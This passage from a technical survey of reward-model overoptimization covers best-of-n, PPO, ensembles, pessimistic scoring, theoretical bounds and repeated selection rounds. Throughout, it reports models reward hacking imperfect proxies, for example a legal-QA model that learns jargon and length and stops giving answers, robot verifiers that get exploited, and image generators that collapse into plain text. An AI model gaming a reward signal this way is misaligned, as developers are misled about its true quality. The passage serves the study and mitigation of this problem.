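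Under best-of-n sampling, the researchers had trouble seeing a decline until they deliberately mislabeled 25% of the comparisons. They tested up to n = 12,500, a KL divergence of 8.4 nats. Generating and scoring that many responses for each of 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours on a high-end graphics processor. With a good enough proxy, the best-of-n peak can therefore lie at an n too large to be practical.

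Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, used the same collection of responses, 12,600 per prompt. They trained proxies with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with either clean labels or 25% of labels wrong, and repeated each run with four random seeds. In some runs they found a hacking threshold, their term for the value of n beyond which gold reward falls. They did not fit the 2022 formula to the curves.

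Both of these studies use a gold model, which could share mistakes with the proxy. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, avoided this problem by counting correct answers. They had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, answer questions from three reasoning benchmarks and used an open reward model to select among up to 512 responses per question. On GSM8K, which contains school-level math problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at n = 512. On a version of BigBench-Hard, which contains difficult reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. The decline therefore also occurs without a gold model. Its size depends heavily on how well the reward model suits the task, and the one they used comes from a project to build a chat assistant.

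### Declines of a different kind

Some failures do not show up as a peak in average quality. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied best-of-n to a model that controls a simulated robot arm. At each decision, the model proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements. A second simulator, the verifier, predicted the result of each sequence and scored it for safety and progress. The researchers introduced known errors into the verifier, either by misplacing objects or by making the arm respond too strongly or too weakly.

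Across all 60 task cases and all three kinds of error, the robot finished the task safely in 43.8% of attempts with no selection and 47.0% with 75 candidates. With an accurate verifier, the figure was 49.8%. The errors removed about half of the possible gain, but more selection still helped on average. The declines come from tasks the researchers chose because they show the effect strongly. In one, handing over a soda, success fell from 50% with 5 candidates to 10% with 75. Choosing among 75 candidates amounts to only about 3.3 nats per decision, so the overall average may still decline with more candidates.

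One kind of failure can become more common even where the average improves. Under the misplaced-object error, Khattar and colleagues applied a rule that accepts only actions predicted to be safe. The rule still chose an unsafe action at 95 decisions with 5 candidates and at 161 with 75. No rule based on the same predictions could have caught these unsafe choices. *CriticHack* (2026) describes a similar pattern in robot policies optimized against a visual reward model. Task success rose while one specific failure became more frequent, which someone looking only for a peak in success would miss.

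In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) found a collapse with no recorded rise before it. They trained the open model Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The proxy was a handwritten formula rather than a learned reward model. It rewarded citations, legal jargon and length, regardless of whether the answer was correct.

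Accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50% to 7.2%, mostly because the model stopped giving answers in the required format. It ended 90% of its responses with a properly formatted yes or no before training, but only 10.9% afterward. On the 35 or so questions it still answered, accuracy was 66%, compared with 56% on the questions it answered before training. That is too few answers to show that the model kept its legal reasoning ability, and on a smaller test set only one of five answers was correct.

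Responses were limited to 256 tokens, and by the end of training they reached that limit. The prompt asked for the answer last, so the model may have been cut off before giving one. Sahoo and Shenk cannot tell whether this happened or the model learned not to commit to an answer, and a test with a higher limit would settle it. Either way, the smooth loss term in the 2022 formula describes the result poorly, because accuracy depended on one line in each response that the proxy did not reward, and training removed most of these lines.

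Accuracy fell from 50% to 44% to 33% across the only three points measured during training, all in the first tenth of the run. With one seed and so few points, no curve was fitted. An initial rise in accuracy was unlikely because nothing in the proxy rewarded the policy for answering correctly more often.

### Held-out accuracy is a poor warning

Developers usually judge a reward model by how well it predicts labels on comparisons outside its training data. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that the loss on such comparisons also indicates how well a proxy reward model will hold up under optimization, but later results mostly suggest that it does not.

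Coste and colleagues trained five proxies on the same data with different random seeds. The proxy with the highest validation loss did not overoptimize under best-of-n, while some with lower losses did. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that, among models of the same size trained with direct methods, a policy's accuracy in ranking held-out pairs had no clear relation to its win rate.

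Raychev and colleagues found that reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than verdict-only judges did at every size, but produced worse policies in seven of eight matched comparisons. Some half-trained reasoning judges also produced better policies than the more accurate finished ones.

A likely reason is that optimization produces responses unlike the held-out ones. Two judges can agree with the gold judge equally often on human-written stories and still make very different mistakes on stories from a policy optimized for their scores. Accuracy can still help developers choose between proxies that differ greatly in size or data, where the 2022 trends are strong. To choose among similar proxies, a developer has to run some optimization and measure the outcome.

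### Stopping at the peak

The simplest remedy is to find the threshold n and use it. Khalaf and colleagues developed a way to find it from one set of responses that have both proxy and gold scores. They convert each proxy score to a percentile u between 0 and 1. Best-of-n picks a response at percentile u with density n × uⁿ⁻¹, so the average gold reward for any n can be calculated from a single curve of gold reward against percentile.

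As an invented example, let gold reward be u − u²⁰. It rises with the proxy score up to about the 85th percentile and then drops to zero at the very top. The average under best-of-n is

n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 20)

This equals 0.45 for a single response, peaks at 0.63 for n = 4 or 5, and falls back to 0.45 at n = 20 and to 0.16 at n = 100. The proxy misranks only the top part of the range, but best-of-n chooses from that part more often as n grows.

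Soft selection keeps n fixed but picks one of the n responses at random, with probability proportional to exp(λ × proxy reward). When λ is zero, every response is equally likely to be chosen, and as λ grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. For four responses that score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, λ = 5 gives probabilities of 63%, 9%, 23% and 5%. A response with a greatly inflated score can still be chosen. A better setting of λ makes this less likely, but the method then sometimes passes over the top-scoring response when it really is the best.

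Khalaf and colleagues tested this in an artificial case where the proxy was right except among its top 5% of responses, where they reversed its relation to gold reward. With the best λ, soft selection earned about 10% more gold reward than best-of-n once n reached about 50. With trained proxies, soft selection reached the peak of the best-of-n curve and stayed there as n grew. It therefore avoids the loss at large n but doesn't raise the peak much. A developer who knows the threshold could get a similar result from ordinary best-of-n with fewer samples.

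Soft selection also did modestly better in the robot experiments. With 75 candidates, the best setting raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% when the verifier's simulated arm was too weak, and from 47.8% to 52.2% when it was too strong. With misplaced objects, safe completion rose only from 44.5% to 45.8% at the best setting. Each figure comes from 600 attempts and has a margin of error of more than three points. Khattar and colleagues also picked the best of four settings after seeing the results, so the true gains may be smaller.

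Two of these results are higher than the 49.8% that strict selection achieved with the accurate verifier. Even accurate scores cover only the next five control steps, so they too are a proxy for finishing the task.

Choosing n or λ this way requires gold scores for a sample of responses. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them once from a stronger model that is too expensive for regular use. The accuracy of the threshold then depends on how accurate that model's scores are.

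### Changing the score

Other remedies correct the proxy reward itself, which can raise the peak as well as delay the decline. They all use pessimism, which means lowering the score of any response the reward model is likely to be wrong about.

Yu and colleagues estimate this from how unusual a response is. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal activations on ordinary responses from the policy. The network's error is larger on unfamiliar text, so it measures how unusual a response is. Their method, called caution, subtracts a multiple of this error from the proxy reward before choosing a response. It needs prompts and responses but no new labels. The table shows peak accuracy and accuracy at n = 512, in percent.

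| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
| Reward model with caution | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |
| Caution alone | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the source of the network's training prompts, the combination has the highest peak and then loses only 1.5 points. On the other two benchmarks, choosing the least unusual response without using the reward model's score works better than the combination. The reward model's scores seem to have done more harm than good there, so the improvement is not evidence that caution makes a poor reward model useful. The network's prediction target also matters. When the network learned to predict activations from a random network, accuracy on GSM8K at n = 512 never exceeded 74.9%, compared with 81.0% when it learned to predict the reward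 model's activations.

An ensemble estimates the risk of error from disagreement between several reward models. Coste and colleagues trained five on the same comparisons, changing only the random seed, and tried three ways to combine their scores:

- the average
- the lowest score, which they call worst-case optimization
- the average minus λ times the variance across the five

Suppose all five models give response A a score of 1.0, while response B gets 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 and 5.0. B has the higher average, 1.2, because of one model's mistake. Using the lowest score instead puts A ahead, 1.0 to 0.1. With λ = 0.5, the variance penalty lowers B's score to −0.6 and leaves A's at 1.0.

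Under best-of-n with 44-million-parameter proxies, ensembles improved gold reward at n = 12,500 by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones, relative to the average single proxy. The worst-case and variance methods showed no decline in this range, but the plain average still overoptimized when labels were noisy. These percentages compare results at the largest n, where single proxies may already have fallen from their peaks, so they overstate the gain over a single proxy when the developer stops before the decline. The gain also looks smaller on individual prompts. With the variance method, the ensemble's choice beat a single proxy's on 57% to 58% of prompts, and on 74% with 1.3-billion-parameter proxies and noisy labels.

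Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the two pessimistic methods reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a small penalty of 0.01 stopped the decline in gold reward without noticeably hurting performance, and gold reward stayed close to its best level even when the researchers extended training from 3,000 to 10,000 steps. A single proxy needed a penalty of 0.2 and ended with clearly lower gold reward. That fits the 2022 finding that a penalty works like early stopping, since a penalty this strong can keep the policy from reaching a higher gold reward.

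Ensembles catch a mistake only when their members score it differently. Five models trained on the same comparisons can all learn to favor longer answers, and then neither the lowest score nor the variance reveals the mistake. Coste and colleagues also kept their reward models fixed throughout training, and they left open whether ensembles would help as much when developers retrain the reward models on new comparisons.

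## What theory says about a single round

Gao and colleagues chose their two formulas because they fit the measurements. Later work derives part of the shape from assumptions about rewards and errors. The early rise in gold reward follows from fairly weak assumptions, but the later fall requires stronger ones. Under some plausible models of error, gold reward never falls.

### Why gold reward rises with the square root of KL

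Suppose that the gold rewards of the starting policy's responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. No policy within K nats of the starting policy can then raise average gold reward by more than

σ × √(2K)

Aouad and colleagues prove this from a general inequality. For any quantity f that depends on the response,

average of f under the new policy ≤ K + log(average of exp(f) under the starting policy)

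The right side exceeds the left side by at least the KL divergence between the new policy and a copy of the starting policy reweighted in proportion to exp(f). A KL divergence is never negative, so the inequality always holds.

Now let f be t × (gold reward − starting average), where t is any positive number. For a normal distribution, the logarithm on the right equals t²σ²/2. Dividing both sides by t gives

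gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

This is true for every t, so the tightest limit comes from the t that minimizes the right side, t = √(2K)/σ. Both terms then equal σ√(K/2), so the limit is σ√(2K).

With σ = 1, a divergence of 2 nats allows a gain of at most 2, and 8 nats allow at most 4. Plotted against d, the limit is a straight line with slope 1.41σ. For normal rewards, a policy that reweights the starting policy in proportion to exp(t × gold reward) reaches this limit exactly, so no lower limit is possible.

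In *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, Mroueh (2024) proved the same bound for any reward whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. Somewhat heavier tails add a term proportional to K to the bound. The proof does not depend on the training method, so a better algorithm cannot beat the bound. It also applies to any score, including the proxy reward, which fits the 2022 finding that proxy reward is nearly linear in d.

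The reinforcement learning formula has infinite slope at d = 0. If gold rewards are close to normal, the bound rules out such fast improvement for any policy, so the formula must fail near the starting point, as Gao and colleagues suspected.

### Comparisons limit what KL can buy

So far the bound ignores how much the developer knows about gold reward. Aouad and colleagues add this in a simplified model. There is a large stock of possible responses, each with an independent, normally distributed gold reward. For any prompt, each response is a suitable answer with probability p. The developer sees the results of M comparisons, on pairs chosen without knowledge of the rewards, and then has to pick a suitable response. The average gain is at most

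σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K in this formula is the earlier bound. The other part comes from counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and on average at most 2pM of them suit a given prompt. The developer knows nothing about other responses, so picking one of them gains nothing on average. At best, the developer picks the response with the highest gold reward among the 2pM. The average maximum of m normal draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log m).

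For example, if p is 1% and M is 300,000, the logarithm is 8.7, so the gain cannot exceed 4.2σ. Allowing more than 8.7 nats of divergence does not raise this limit. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the logarithm to 11.0 and the limit by 12%, to 4.7σ.

If the developer compares every pair among about √(2M) responses, the results give a complete ranking, and a policy that picks from the top of it achieves a gain of the same order as the upper limit. When K and M are large, this gain is within a factor of √2 of the limit. Noisy labels don't change the upper limit, and the achievable gain keeps the same form with a constant that depends on the noise.

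Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL limit should grow in line with log(pM). A developer who raises it more slowly misses possible improvement, and one who raises it faster, they warn, risks overoptimization. The theorem supports the claim about missed improvement but not the warning about overoptimization, because a limit can stop rising without the gold reward falling.

In the model, gold reward never falls. The proxy in Aouad and colleagues' proof is the best possible estimate of each response's gold reward, given the comparisons. Average proxy reward therefore equals average gold reward for every policy, and more optimization raises both until they level off. Gold reward can fall only if the proxy is a worse estimate than the best one possible from its training data.

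The model also leaves out generalization, which is the main purpose of a reward model. Because all gold rewards are independent in the model, a comparison gives no information about responses outside it, whereas a real reward model learns patterns that it applies to new text. The number p represents this only crudely. The good fits to √(log M) described earlier therefore support the form of the law, but they are little evidence that this counting argument explains it.

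### When gold reward never falls

In the simplest case, regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. Suppose the gold reward and the noise both have a variance of 1.

The proxy reward has a variance of 2, so the best policy at a KL divergence of K nats raises the mean proxy reward by √2 × √(2K), or 2√K, and half of that increase is gold reward.

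| KL (nats) | Gain in proxy reward | Gain in gold reward | Gold gain with a perfect proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 2.8 |
| 16 | 8 | 4 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 20 | 10 | 14.1 |

The noise reduces the possible gain by 29% at every distance. Gold reward is still linear in d, so in the best-of-n formula the noise lowers a and leaves b at zero.

A theorem in *Catastrophic Goodhart* extends this beyond normal distributions. If the error is independent of gold reward and the probability of large errors falls faster than exponentially, gold reward grows without limit as the developer relaxes the KL penalty. If the probability falls only exponentially, gold reward levels off. For example, if gold reward is normal with a variance of 1 and the chance of an error above x falls as exp(−x), responses above a very high proxy score have an average gold reward of about 1, and raising the threshold further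 doesn't increase it.

### Errors that grow away from the training data

The errors of real reward models are probably not independent of quality. A reward model that learned to favor length overestimates very long answers in particular, and optimization selects those answers.

A small invented model reproduces the 2022 best-of-n curve exactly. Let proxy rewards under the starting policy be normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and let a response with proxy reward u have an average gold reward of u − 0.1u². About 95% of the starting policy's responses have u between −2 and 2, where the correction is at most 0.4, so comparisons drawn from that policy would contain only weak signs of it. The best KL-constrained policy shifts the average of u to √2 × d without changing its spread. Average gold reward therefore changes by

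√2 × d − 0.1 × (√2 × d)² = d(1.41 − 0.2 d)

This is the best-of-n formula with a = 1.41 and b = 0.2. Gold reward peaks at d = 3.5, or 12.5 nats, where the average proxy reward is 5. A quadratic loss therefore appears whenever the reward model's overestimate grows with the square of its score. No theorem explains why a reward model's errors should grow at that rate.

Mroueh derives a similar expression in a more general setting. If the proxy's overestimate grows at least in proportion to the KL divergence, with constant δ, gold reward gains at most σ√(2K) − δK. Mroueh offers this to explain the 2022 decline. The bound has the right shape, but it eventually falls only because the overestimate is assumed to grow this way. The K in the second term is also the KL divergence of a different policy, one optimized for gold reward instead of the proxy.

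Gold reward can fall by a large amount while proxy reward keeps rising only if the reward model makes large errors on some responses. If the proxy is never wrong by more than ε on any response, gold reward always stays within ε of proxy reward. As long as proxy reward rises, gold reward can therefore never drop more than 2ε below an earlier level.

It doesn't help if the errors average out. *Catastrophic Goodhart* has an example in which gold reward is normal with a variance of 1, and the proxy is exactly right about every response whose gold reward lies outside the range from −1 to 1. For the mediocre responses inside that range, it adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 and an average of zero. Almost all very high proxy rewards then belong to lucky mediocre responses. Above a proxy reward of 4, they outnumber the excellent responses by more than 500 to 1. Keeping only responses with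 a proxy reward above 1 gives an average gold reward of 0.74, and raising the threshold to 4 lowers it to 0.32. (The paper gives the eventual limit as zero. It is actually 1, because at extreme thresholds the survivors come from the top of the mediocre range.)

### Rare but enormous errors

The noise model also fails when the error has a heavy tail, meaning one that shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Very large errors are then rare, but likely enough that a policy can exploit them while hardly changing.

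Suppose the chance that a response's error exceeds x is 1/x³ for any x above 1. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion responses from the starting policy. A policy that produces them 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the starting policy, gains about 15 in average proxy reward with a divergence of 0.15 nats. A policy that instead produces errors above a million once in 100,000 responses gains the same 15 with a divergence of 0.0003 nats. If the proxy reward were normally distributed with variance 1, the same gain would require at least 112 nats.

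Gold reward hardly changes in either case, since the policy answers almost every prompt as before. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that this is possible for any heavy-tailed proxy reward, so a limit on KL gives no protection. It does not prove that reinforcement learning would find such a policy, which depends on how training proceeds. For selection, it proves that if the error is independent of gold reward and has a heavy enough tail, keeping only responses above an ever higher proxy-reward threshold brings average gold reward back to where it started. Best-of-n works in much the same way, so its gold reward should also rise and then fall back.

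The paper tested two open reward models, of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, for heavy tails. It scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model and, for the larger one, 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The rewards looked roughly normal, except that the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. The paper also used a search algorithm to find token sequences that the larger model scored highly. A chat model that output the best of these 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats from the original chat model and gain only 0.026 in average reward. This result is far from heavy-tailed, though the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences.

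If these models are typical, heavy tails do not explain the 2022 decline, and the paper attributes it to errors that depend on quality. Gao and colleagues reached a similar view, attributing the decline to responses unlike the training data. This explanation can also account for falls below the starting level, which heavy-tailed independent errors cannot produce. Those errors make selection random, so they can at most bring gold reward back to where it started. In Sahoo and Shenk's run on legal questions, accuracy fell from 50% to 7.2%. A fall that large requires a proxy that scores bad responses higher, or at least one that does not measure something that training then destroys.

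### What the average error can guarantee

A developer rarely knows how a reward model's errors are distributed. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, assume only that the developer knows their average size on the starting policy's responses. They call the average squared error ε² and measure how far best-of-n falls short of some better policy. Apart from constants and a logarithm, the shortfall is at most

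C/n + √n × ε

for rewards between 0 and 1. C is the coverage coefficient, which is large if the starting policy rarely gives the responses that the better policy prefers. If the better policy always gives an answer that the starting policy gives one time in ten, C is 10.

The first term shrinks because more draws are more likely to include a good response. The second grows because best-of-n chooses from n draws, so it can return any given response up to n times as often as the starting policy does. The average squared error on its choices is therefore at most n × ε², and the average error is at most √n × ε.

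With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the sum is 1.03 at n = 10, falls to its minimum of 0.19 near n = 160, and rises to 0.33 at n = 1,000. By n = 10,000 it is about 1, which is too large to provide any guarantee.

Huang and colleagues also proved that results can be as bad as the guarantee allows, although a worsening guarantee does not always mean worsening results. For example, suppose one worthless response has probability 1/n under the starting policy, and the reward model overrates it by √n × ε. If the reward model makes no other errors, the average squared error is ε². Best-of-n draws the worthless response about 63% of the time, and selects it whenever it is drawn if its inflated score beats the others. With ε = 0.01 and n = 10,000, best-of-n would then return the worthless response most of the time, but a developer who checked a thousand responses from the starting policy would probably never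 see it.

The worst case is different for each n, so this does not mean that any one reward model gets worse at this rate. The measured curves are much milder. Between n = 1,000 and n = 60,000, the second term grows almost eightfold, while the loss term in the 2022 formula, b × d², grows by only 70%. The reward models that Gao and colleagues trained evidently did not have their errors where they would do the most damage.

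As a remedy, Huang and colleagues replace the KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence. This penalty averages the squared change in each response's probability, so it rises much more sharply when a policy greatly favors rare responses. The best policy under it weights each response in proportion to its score above a cutoff, rather than to the exponential of its score. For the four responses scoring 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, a moderate penalty gives weights of 39%, 19%, 29% and 14%, and a weak one gives 75%, 0%, 25% and 0%.

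Their algorithm draws n responses to find the cutoff and then samples with these weights. Its guarantee does not get worse as n grows, because the penalty rather than n controls how far the policy moves. With the right penalty strength, the shortfall is of order √C × ε, and they prove that no method can do better in general. Even with the best n, the guarantee for best-of-n is only a shortfall of order ε^(2/3), which is larger when ε is small. On GSM8K, accuracy under best-of-n rose and then fell, as in the experiments of Yu and colleagues, while accuracy under the new algorithm stayed close to its best level. Developers still have to choose the penalty strength, and the ideal value depends on C and ε, which they don't know.

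### Best-of-n is close to the best possible policy

Aouad and colleagues used an exponentially weighted policy as a stand-in for ideal reinforcement learning. This policy achieves the highest possible average proxy reward for a given KL divergence.

The gain in proxy reward from best-of-n is surprisingly close to the largest that any policy could achieve at the same KL divergence, K. If proxy rewards are normal with a standard deviation of 1, that limit is √(2K), and the gain from best-of-n is the average maximum of n standard normal draws.

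| n | KL (nats) | Largest possible gain | Gain from best-of-n | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.13 | 1.03 | 91% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.92 | 1.77 | 92% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.69 | 2.51 | 93% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.44 | 3.24 | 94% |

Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, proved that the policies themselves converge in the sense that, with n set to exp(K), the divergence between best-of-n and the ideal policy, divided by response length, goes to zero as responses get longer. The proof assumes that the language model picks every token independently of the others and that the reward is a sum over tokens, neither of which is true of a real system. Yang and colleagues also compared the policies numerically on randomly generated distributions. With more than 1,000 possible outputs, the divergence stayed below 0.01 nats for every n up to 1,000, so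 the policies' output probabilities differ by at most about 7% in total. With fewer than 10 outputs, it stayed below 0.5 nats, which allows a large difference.

Two policies can also have nearly the same win rate but different output probabilities. In an example from Beirami and colleagues, the starting policy gives three outputs, ordered from worst to best, with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. Best-of-4 changes these to 0.01, 0.65 and 0.34. The ideal policy, which has the highest win rate at the same KL, gives 0.04, 0.55 and 0.41. Against the starting policy, best-of-4 wins 71.7% of the time and the ideal policy 72.4%, counting ties as half a win.

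All of this depends on the KL of best-of-n, for which researchers use the formula log n − (n − 1)/n. Mroueh proved that this is an upper bound, and the proof can be explained with percentiles. The starting policy produces every percentile of proxy reward equally often, while best-of-n favors the high ones, and the divergence between these two distributions of percentiles is exactly log n − (n − 1)/n. The divergence between the policies is the same if each percentile belongs to a different response, and smaller if many percentiles share one response.

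Beirami and colleagues worked out how much the usual formula for best-of-n's KL divergence, log n − (n − 1)/n, overstates the true value. If no response has a probability above one in a billion, the formula is off by at most 0.002 nats at n = 1,000. If the best response has a probability of 10%, the true divergence never exceeds 2.3 nats, while the formula gives 5.9 at n = 1,000 and keeps growing with n. For a prompt such as "What is the capital of France?", they found a clear error by n = 20. Long, varied answers rarely repeat, so the formula is probably accurate for most of the prompts in overoptimization experiments. Where it overstates the divergence, best-of-n achieved its gold reward with less KL than the published curves show.

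### Does PPO explain the difference between the formulas?

If reinforcement learning reached the ideal policy, its gold reward should follow nearly the same curve as best-of-n. In the 2022 experiments, it instead peaked at a far larger KL and then fell much more slowly. This suggests that the logarithmic formula describes how PPO changes a policy, and that reinforcement learning in general need not follow it.

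Several of the 2022 results support this. At the same KL, PPO had much less proxy reward than best-of-n. In Yang and colleagues' analysis, a policy's divergence from the ideal policy with the same KL is proportional to the proxy reward it is missing, so PPO's policies were far from ideal. Runs with a KL penalty also had more proxy reward at a given KL than runs without one, so the unpenalized runs had not reached the maximum. The error in the best-of-n formula for KL can't explain the gap between PPO and best-of-n, because correcting it would move the best-of-n curve to smaller KL and widen the gap.

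In its simplest version, the inference is that PPO arrives at the same behavior as best-of-n and wastes KL on changes that don't affect reward. This could explain the slow logarithmic decline only if the wasted share grew during training. If PPO wasted a fixed share, say three quarters, every distance would double, and d(a − b d) would become d(a/2 − b d/4), which is a stretched curve but still quadratic.

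The second test plots gold reward against proxy reward, which removes KL from the comparison. PPO's curve starts lower than best-of-n's and peaks higher. The curves would coincide if both methods produced the same responses, so PPO must produce different ones, some of which are better.

The ideal curves may also coincide less closely than the theorems suggest. Best-of-n uses the same n for every prompt, but reinforcement learning limits the average KL, so an ideal policy would change more on prompts where its responses vary more in quality. If σ is 0.5 for half the prompts and 1.5 for the other half, varying the amount of change in this way raises the largest possible gain by 12%. The theorems also concern proxy reward, and two policies that agree on 93% of their output can still differ in gold reward if the other 7% contains the reward model's worst mistakes.

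The two formulas also come from different ranges of distance. Gao and colleagues could run best-of-n only to about 10 nats, and much of the decline under reinforcement learning happens beyond that. Nobody knows whether best-of-n would still follow a quadratic at 50 nats. The invented model with the 0.1u² correction predicts a quadratic at every distance for the ideal policy, but only because the correction keeps growing at the same rate.

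It is therefore reasonable to attribute most of the difference in KL to PPO, but it is less certain that PPO explains the logarithm. A direct test would train a policy with PPO against a proxy and compare its gold reward with that of the ideal policy for the same proxy at the same KL. Aouad and colleagues' reweighted responses provide only the ideal policy's gold reward.

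## Repeated selection against an unchanged reward model

A developer who has distilled best-of-n choices into the policy can sample from the new policy and select again with the same reward model. If the distillation is perfect, several rounds with a small n produce exactly the same policy as one round with a much larger n. The reward model's errors stay the same across rounds, so gold reward rises and falls along the single-round curve. Repeated rounds need far fewer samples, however, and a few dozen per prompt can take the policy as far as tens of millions would in one round.

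### Rounds multiply n

Two rounds of best-of-2 against the same reward model are equivalent to one round of best-of-4. If we draw four responses from the starting policy, pair them up, and keep the one with the higher proxy reward in each pair, each winner is a best-of-2 response. Picking the winner with the higher proxy reward applies best-of-2 to a policy that already gives best-of-2 responses, and it selects the response with the highest proxy reward of the original four.

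The general proof uses percentiles. Let u be a response's percentile by proxy reward among the starting policy's responses, on a scale from 0 to 1. A single draw falls at or below u with probability u. Best-of-N returns a response at or below u only if all N draws are at or below it, which has probability u^N. After perfect distillation, this is the probability for a single draw from the new policy. In the second round, all N draws from that policy must again fall at or below u, which has probability

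(u^N)^N = u^(N²)

After M rounds the probability is u^(N^M), the same as for one best-of-N^M choice from the starting policy. This also holds when responses repeat. In the two-outcome case, where the starting policy gives a bad answer half the time, one round of best-of-2 lowers the probability of a bad answer to 1/4 and a second round lowers it to 1/16. A single best-of-4 choice from the starting policy also gives 1/16.

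*BOND*, a 2024 paper by Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues at Google DeepMind, builds a training method on this identity. The table shows five rounds of best-of-4. Proxy rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and gold reward follows the illustrative best-of-n curve used earlier, d(0.8 − 0.2d).

| Round | Equivalent n | KL from the start (nats) | d | Gain in proxy reward | Gold reward |
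|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.03 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 1.77 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 2.34 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 256 | 4.55 | 2.13 | 2.83 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 5.93 | 2.44 | 3.25 | 0.76 |

Five rounds of best-of-4 sampling use 20 samples per prompt and have the same effect as one round of best-of-1,024. With n = 1,024, the formula log n − (n − 1)/n gives a total KL divergence of 5.93 nats from the initial policy. Each round moves the policy 0.64 nats from the one before, but adding these divergences gives only 3.18 nats. Adding the distances d = √KL instead gives 3.99, which corresponds to about 15.9 nats. In the formula, the logarithms add up across rounds, but nearly one nat is subtracted only once. The final policy mostly gives responses whose probability the early rounds raised the most, so the first round contributes 1.38 nats to the total and the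 last only 0.64.

The total gain in proxy reward over five rounds is also well below five times the first round's gain of 1.03 standard deviations. The fifth round adds only 0.42, because selected responses have more similar scores than unselected ones, which leaves less to gain from choosing among them.

Gold reward is close to its peak after the fourth round and falls in the fifth. Each round starts from the policy that the previous one produced, so losses past the peak add up across rounds. The curve does not worsen between rounds or get steeper at a given d.

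With these coefficients, gold reward falls below its starting level in the thirteenth round, after 52 samples per prompt. Reaching the same point in a single round would take 67 million samples per prompt. The exact round is an extrapolation, because the policy is by then 17 nats from the initial policy and Gao and colleagues tested the formula only up to about 10. But repeated rounds clearly reduce the number of samples needed. Coste and colleagues had trouble seeing any decline with n as high as 12,500, and seven rounds of best-of-4 apply more selection than that with 28 samples per prompt.

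### A KL penalty that follows the policy

Reinforcement learning behaves in a similar way if the developer measures the KL penalty from the last round's policy. With a penalty of strength β, the ideal policy reweights the starting policy by exp(proxy reward / β). If this policy becomes the reference for the next round, training multiplies by the same factor again. After k rounds the factor is

exp(k × proxy reward / β)

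which is what one round would give with a penalty of β/k. For example, take two equally likely responses with proxy rewards one unit apart, and let β be 1. One round gives the higher-scoring response a probability of 73%, and five rounds give it 99.3%.

The change in each round can look small even when the total change is large. If proxy rewards are normal with a standard deviation of 1 and β is 1, each round raises the average proxy reward by 1 and produces a policy with a KL divergence of 0.5 nats from the previous one. A developer who monitored only the divergence within each round would see 0.5 nats every time. But the shifts are all in the same direction, so after five rounds the policy is 12.5 nats from the start rather than 2.5. In the earlier invented model, where a response with proxy reward u has an average gold reward of u − 0.1u², gold reward peaks after five rounds and returns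 to its starting level after ten.

Best-of-N fits the same pattern. Sessa and colleagues show that best-of-N sampling is equivalent to ideal reinforcement learning in which the reward is the logarithm of a response's percentile and β is 1/(N − 1). For best-of-4, β is 1/3. Five rounds reduce it to 1/1,023, rather than the 1/15 that a fixed reward would give, because each round recalculates the percentiles among the current policy's responses, which multiplies the log percentile by four.

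Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, derive the β/k result for diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. They call the effect accumulated tilting and argue that it leads to reward hacking when the reward model is imperfect. The derivation assumes that every round reaches its ideal policy. Developers often update the reference gradually, as a moving average of the model's weights. The formula is then no longer exact, but Zhu and colleagues expect the tilt to build up in the same way, more slowly.

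They tested this on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open image generator, with a reward for rendering legible text. When the reference followed the model quickly, reward rose faster, but the KL divergence from the original model became large and unstable, and the images turned into plain text on flat backgrounds. DiffusionNFT, an earlier method with a moving reference, raised text accuracy from 0.59 to 0.97, but its score from ImageReward, a separate model of human preferences, fell from 0.87 to −0.81. The team's own method reached a text accuracy of 0.92 and kept the ImageReward score at 0.87. The two methods differ in several ways, so the comparison of slow and fast references is better evidence about the reference's effect. But that comparison was small, and the decline in quality is visible mainly in sample images.

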